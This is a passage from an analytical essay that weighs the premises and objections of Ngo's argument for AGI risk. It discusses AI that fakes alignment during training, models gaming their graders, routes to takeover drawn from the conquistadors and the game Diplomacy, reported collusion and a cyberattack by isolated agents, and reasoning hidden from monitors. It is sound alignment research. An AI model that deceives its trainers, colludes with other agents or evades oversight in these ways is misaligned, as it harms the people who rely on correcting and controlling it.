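where rₜ is the reward *t* steps from now and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one action earns 1 now and another earns nothing now but 10 at the next step. With γ = 0.9 the delayed reward is worth 9 and the agent learns to wait. With γ = 0 it learns to take the 1.

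A system trained in this way can still do long-term work if the person rewarding it plans ahead. Christiano had earlier proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take whichever action a human overseer would rate most highly. The overseer considers an action's effects over the next ten years, so the agent only has to predict the rating.

The published report gives the idea little more than a sentence, in which Ngo presents it as an attempt to build agents that consider only restricted types of plan. He is right to call it an attempt, because setting γ to 0 limits what training rewards, and the trained system may still think about other things. For example, GLM-5.3 sometimes thought about what would happen after an episode ended, even though reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from its own episode.

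The difference matters because of a mechanism that Ngo and his co-authors describe in the later paper. An AI's own goal may favour one action while the training reward favours another. If the AI plans only for the present, it acts on its goal, scores badly, and is changed by training until it behaves. If it plans far ahead, it does what the trainers want until training ends, so training doesn't change its goal and it can act on that goal afterwards. Short-sighted thinking would therefore expose a bad goal to correction, which is a better argument for myopia than any in the 2020 report, though it works only if the thinking really is short-sighted. Graves and Ngo also discussed whether simulated tests can expose treachery.

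Christiano also questioned relying on generalisation without fine-tuning, which is further training on the task the AI will actually do. In Ngo's example, an AI chief executive learns general skills elsewhere and then runs a company. But its developers could keep training it on the company's real decisions and correct it whenever its goals differed from what they had hoped for. Premise 3 looks considerably weaker if they correct every bad generalisation.

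Ngo's October 2020 rewrite of the report's alignment section partly answers this objection. He argues there that a reward function is a tool for shaping an AI's motivations through the examples drawn from it, not a definition of what the AI will want. On that view, data from real tasks can also shape those motivations, so fine-tuning is another tool for developers and no longer seems to be missing from the argument. The rewrite may have been a response to Christiano's comment, but this is an inference, since members of the public had also responded to the first version by then.

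Ngo and his co-authors replied more fully in a note to the later paper. They assume that training stops at some point, partly because developers usually stop it, and add that continued training may correct an AI too late. In one experiment, an agent that was still learning had to chop trees, and it chopped down all of them before it learned to leave some standing so that more would grow. Developers can accept that mistake in a simulated forest, but an AI with real power could do permanent damage before training corrected it. Whether the correction would come in time is a question about premise 4 as much as premise 3.

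The 2022 paper also changed the main reason for expecting bad goals. Ngo still relied on generalisation, but he gave more weight to the rewards. Human raters make consistent mistakes, so an AI can score higher by being convincing than by being truthful, and this advantage grows once the AI understands how its training works. In Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), he described his aim as establishing power-seeking by misaligned AGI as "a credible scientific hypothesis". This is a more modest claim than the one in the paper's first abstract, which used the word "likely".

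Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board by November 2026, had much the same worry that month. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his fear that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his figure for the coming year alone. He still sees value in correcting AIs through better feedback. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he expected better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

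## Objections from history, economics and games about AI taking control

Ngo's premise 4 is that misaligned superintelligent agents would gain control of humanity's future. He is more confident in it than in premises 2 and 3, but he doesn't think they would gain control automatically. His section on control opens by imagining a modern human dropped into the stone age. This person would know far more science than anyone else alive, yet Ngo very much doubts that they could take over the world. He adds that taking over the world is very hard in general, partly because people in power act when they see their position slipping.

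Ngo names four factors that affect whether humans keep control. The first is speed, since a slow transition gives people time to react. The second is transparency, which would let developers notice a treacherous plan and shut the system down before it acts. The third is constrained deployment, such as running an AI on secure hardware and allowing it only approved actions. The fourth is political and economic coordination, since without it a cautious developer may lose out to a careless one.

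The stone-age visitor has only one body, travels slowly, and finds little infrastructure to use. An AI takes far less compute to run than to train, so a misaligned one with internet access could make thousands of copies of itself on hardware it bought or hacked. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on how much of the visitor's weakness comes from isolation and how much from the difficulty of conquest itself.

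### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo thought conquest was easier than the stone-age example suggests. He cited three expeditions that he describes in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

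Better technology helped all three, but Kokotajlo doubts it was enough. He imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and he doesn't think they would have conquered Mexico. He attributes the difference to the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from earlier conquests. If he is right, an AI might need only a moderate advantage over its opponents. It might not need a robot army either, because a human faction with AI advisers could defeat the others and end up taking orders from its advisers.

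In the Commentary, Kokotajlo guessed that the best-placed modern person, if sent back to the 1800s, would have a 10% chance of taking over the world, a figure nobody can test. Max Daniel doubted it but moved partway towards Kokotajlo's view. Ngo replied by pointing to infrastructure. A visitor to the 1800s would find banks, factories, printing presses and organised armies, none of which existed in the stone age. This explains how both men could be right about their own examples, but it also makes premise 4 more plausible, since an AI would arrive in a world with much more infrastructure than either visitor would find.

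The history supports Kokotajlo's argument less than he allows. He gave little weight to disease, and Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the AI Impacts post that Old World epidemics, especially smallpox, were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo added a caveat, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

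The historian Matthew Restall gives disease a larger role in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He names three main causes: epidemics, divisions among the native peoples, and steel weapons. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. Barnett overstated his case too. He wrote that the diseases were already endemic when Cortés arrived, but smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, a year after the landing. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, who did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that attacked the Aztec capital.

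Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection that disease explains the conquests, since no plague helped him. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and Kokotajlo is wrong that he had completed his plan by 1513. Afonso's attack on Aden failed that year, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515.

Kokotajlo also denies that he picked out the successes, arguing that few conquistadors failed, but several did. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose army Cortés had defeated and absorbed in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto's larger expedition to the same region conquered nothing. The evidence for the conquistadors' cunning is also problematic because much of it comes from the conquistadors themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that their letters and memoirs presented an exploitative project as a just war.

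The three cases show that a small group can take control of a much larger society, but the societies in the Americas were divided and in crisis. Kokotajlo should have kept his caveat about this. It would barely weaken his argument about AI, because a rapid transition to advanced AI could easily be a time of chaos and disruption.

### Harm without long-term goals

The conquests also raised a problem for premise 2. Europeans had power and didn't care about the people they conquered, and they did them great harm without having long-term or insatiable goals. In *Conquest*, Winter discusses the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who described massacres by Diego Velázquez in Cuba, Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru. None of these men needed long-term goals to do this. The objection moved Ngo more than any other in the discussion of control. He accepted it and said that he would reformulate his argument.

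Several passages in the published text may be the result, though this is an inference. In the part on goals and agency, *AGI safety from first principles* describes the basic worry as AIs that "gain too much power over humans" and then use it in ways people don't endorse. This fits the objection well because it doesn't mention the scale of the AIs' goals. Ngo's remarks about humanity conquering the world without planning to also fit. So does his example of an AI that gains power without aiming for it, an agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how it affects society.

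The reformulation was limited, since Ngo set accidental power aside and kept large-scale goals in premise 2. He could have weakened the premise to cover goals like those of Cortés, who wanted wealth and status within his own lifetime. That ambition is much smaller than shaping the next thousand years but much larger than getting a cup of coffee, and an AI with goals of that size would be dangerous if it had enough power.

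A weaker premise 2 is more likely to be true, since every agent that meets the strict version also meets the weaker one. The probability of the whole argument may not rise as much, because agents with modest goals may put less effort into gaining power, which makes premise 4 less certain once the argument includes them. The objection is strongest where people hand power to AIs anyway, because even an unambitious AI can then gain power without having to take it.

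### A test with Diplomacy

The Commentary includes a proposal to use the board game Diplomacy to test how much strategic and diplomatic skill is worth. In the game, seven players each control a European great power, negotiate in private and can break their promises. One expert would play against six less skilled players. If skill made no difference, the expert would win 1 game in 7, or about 14%. A win rate of 80% would suggest that takeover is easy.

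Winning 80% of games against six opponents is a demanding threshold. The opponents share the remaining 20% of wins, or about 3.3% each, so the expert wins 24 times as often as the average opponent.

Ngo objected to the Diplomacy test and then retracted part of his objection. There are still good reasons not to read the result as a probability of takeover. The game is too easy as a model of takeover because the expert starts with about a seventh of the power on the board, whereas a newly trained AI starts with none of its own. In other ways it is too hard, because every player knows that the others want to conquer Europe, and nobody can invent a weapon or copy themselves. An 80% win rate would show that skill at negotiation can turn an equal share of power into nearly all of it, but not how an AI would get that share.

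Meta's researchers have since built Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy using a language model to negotiate and a planning system to choose moves (*Science*, 2022). In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than once. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

Cicero therefore scored about twice as many points as a typical opponent, which is far from 24 times, even allowing for the difference between points and wins. But its opponents were league players rather than novices, and it was strong rather than superhuman. The result is some evidence against Kokotajlo's inference from the conquistadors that a modest advantage in skill is enough to dominate, though it is little evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

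### Returns to research and the speed of takeoff

Speed matters to premise 4 because people with decades to respond can try things they couldn't try in a month. Ngo expects AGIs to eventually do the vast majority of AI research. He asks whether an AGI more intelligent by some amount δ could build a successor more intelligent by more than δ. If so, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If not, the gains shrink with each generation.

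Max Daniel's reason for doubt came from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to sustain a steady rate of progress. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a doubling of effort about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the American economy must double every 13 years to keep growth constant. AIs that did research would face the same rising difficulty.

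Ngo's answer depends on how much research AIs could add. If they increased the total a thousandfold, that would be about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), enough to offset about 130 years of rising research difficulty at the economy-wide rate.

Those 130 years of progress wouldn't arrive at once, however. Let *D* be the effort needed to keep progress at its old pace, with today's effort as 1. At the old pace, *D* doubles every 13 years. With a thousand times today's effort, progress runs at 1,000/*D* times the old pace, so

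d*D*/d*t* = (ln 2 / 13) × *D* × (1,000 / *D*) ≈ 53 per year,

and after *t* years *D* ≈ 1 + 53*t*. The first doubling takes about a week. After one year *D* is about 54, which corresponds to 75 years of progress at the old pace. The tenth doubling takes until year 19, by which time progress has slowed to roughly its old pace.

So Daniel's evidence is compatible with an extremely fast first year, but a thousandfold increase in research effort isn't enough for progress to keep accelerating. The AIs would have to use their discoveries to increase research effort again, as Ngo's question about δ supposes. The calculation also assumes that a thousand times as many researchers get a thousand times as much done, which is optimistic because they may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments.

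Another dispute was about an argument for gradual progress: many researchers are competing to build general abilities into AI, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy improvement that would produce a sudden jump. Evolution looks like a counterexample, because animals competed for hundreds of millions of years and then one lineage pulled far ahead of the rest within a few million. The published report suggests that culture may have been an easy improvement that evolution had missed.

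Evolution is weak evidence either way. It can only keep changes that help immediately, and it wasn't directed at producing intelligence, while AI companies are trying to produce it and copy each other's successes. Still, competition hasn't kept the pace of AI progress constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, appeared in 2024. That evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

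The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year, whereas the new rate is tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, which discussed an earlier update, had already put the rate at tenfold and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

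METR's time horizon trend is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear how far the trend extends to research as a whole. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so if models are weak at it, that could hold back the feedback loop that Ngo describes.

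The loop has nonetheless started. Newsroom America also reports METR's finding that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubled pace is far short of the thousandfold case. But Ngo said the loop might not make much difference until AIs were already superhuman, and it seems to be making some difference before then.

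### Open models, cautious adopters and interpretability

Gleave raised the issue of openly available models, which matters for constrained deployment. A company can't extend the limits on its own AI to a model that anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the strongest closed ones, so restrictions on a dangerous ability may delay its spread by only that long.

Gleave also raised collusion among AIs. In the published text, Ngo argues that AIs with misaligned goals would have an incentive to work together while humans and aligned AIs held most of the power. They could also win each other's trust in ways that people can't, for instance by sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated and taken part in a joint cyberattack, even though they were supposed to be isolated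 from one another. This shows that agents can coordinate against their developers' wishes, though these agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to take power.

Garfinkel thought that adopters might be more cautious than the argument assumes. Someone who runs a company or an army has a strong reason not to give control to a system that might turn on them. That reason is strongest when the danger is obvious and falls on the person taking the risk. So far, such caution hasn't slowed adoption much. Anthropic has had to investigate cyber exploits by AI systems against real people and organisations, yet it still relies on its models for research and recently had a successful stock market launch. These incidents were small compared with what Ngo fears, and a worse one might make people more careful.

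Graves stressed the limits of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and these limits have turned out to be serious. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand fully how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work that should help with safety within about 18 months. In December 2025, Smith and co-authors described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

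Anthropic made the change partly because a less ambitious kind of transparency is under threat. Developers can currently learn a lot by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
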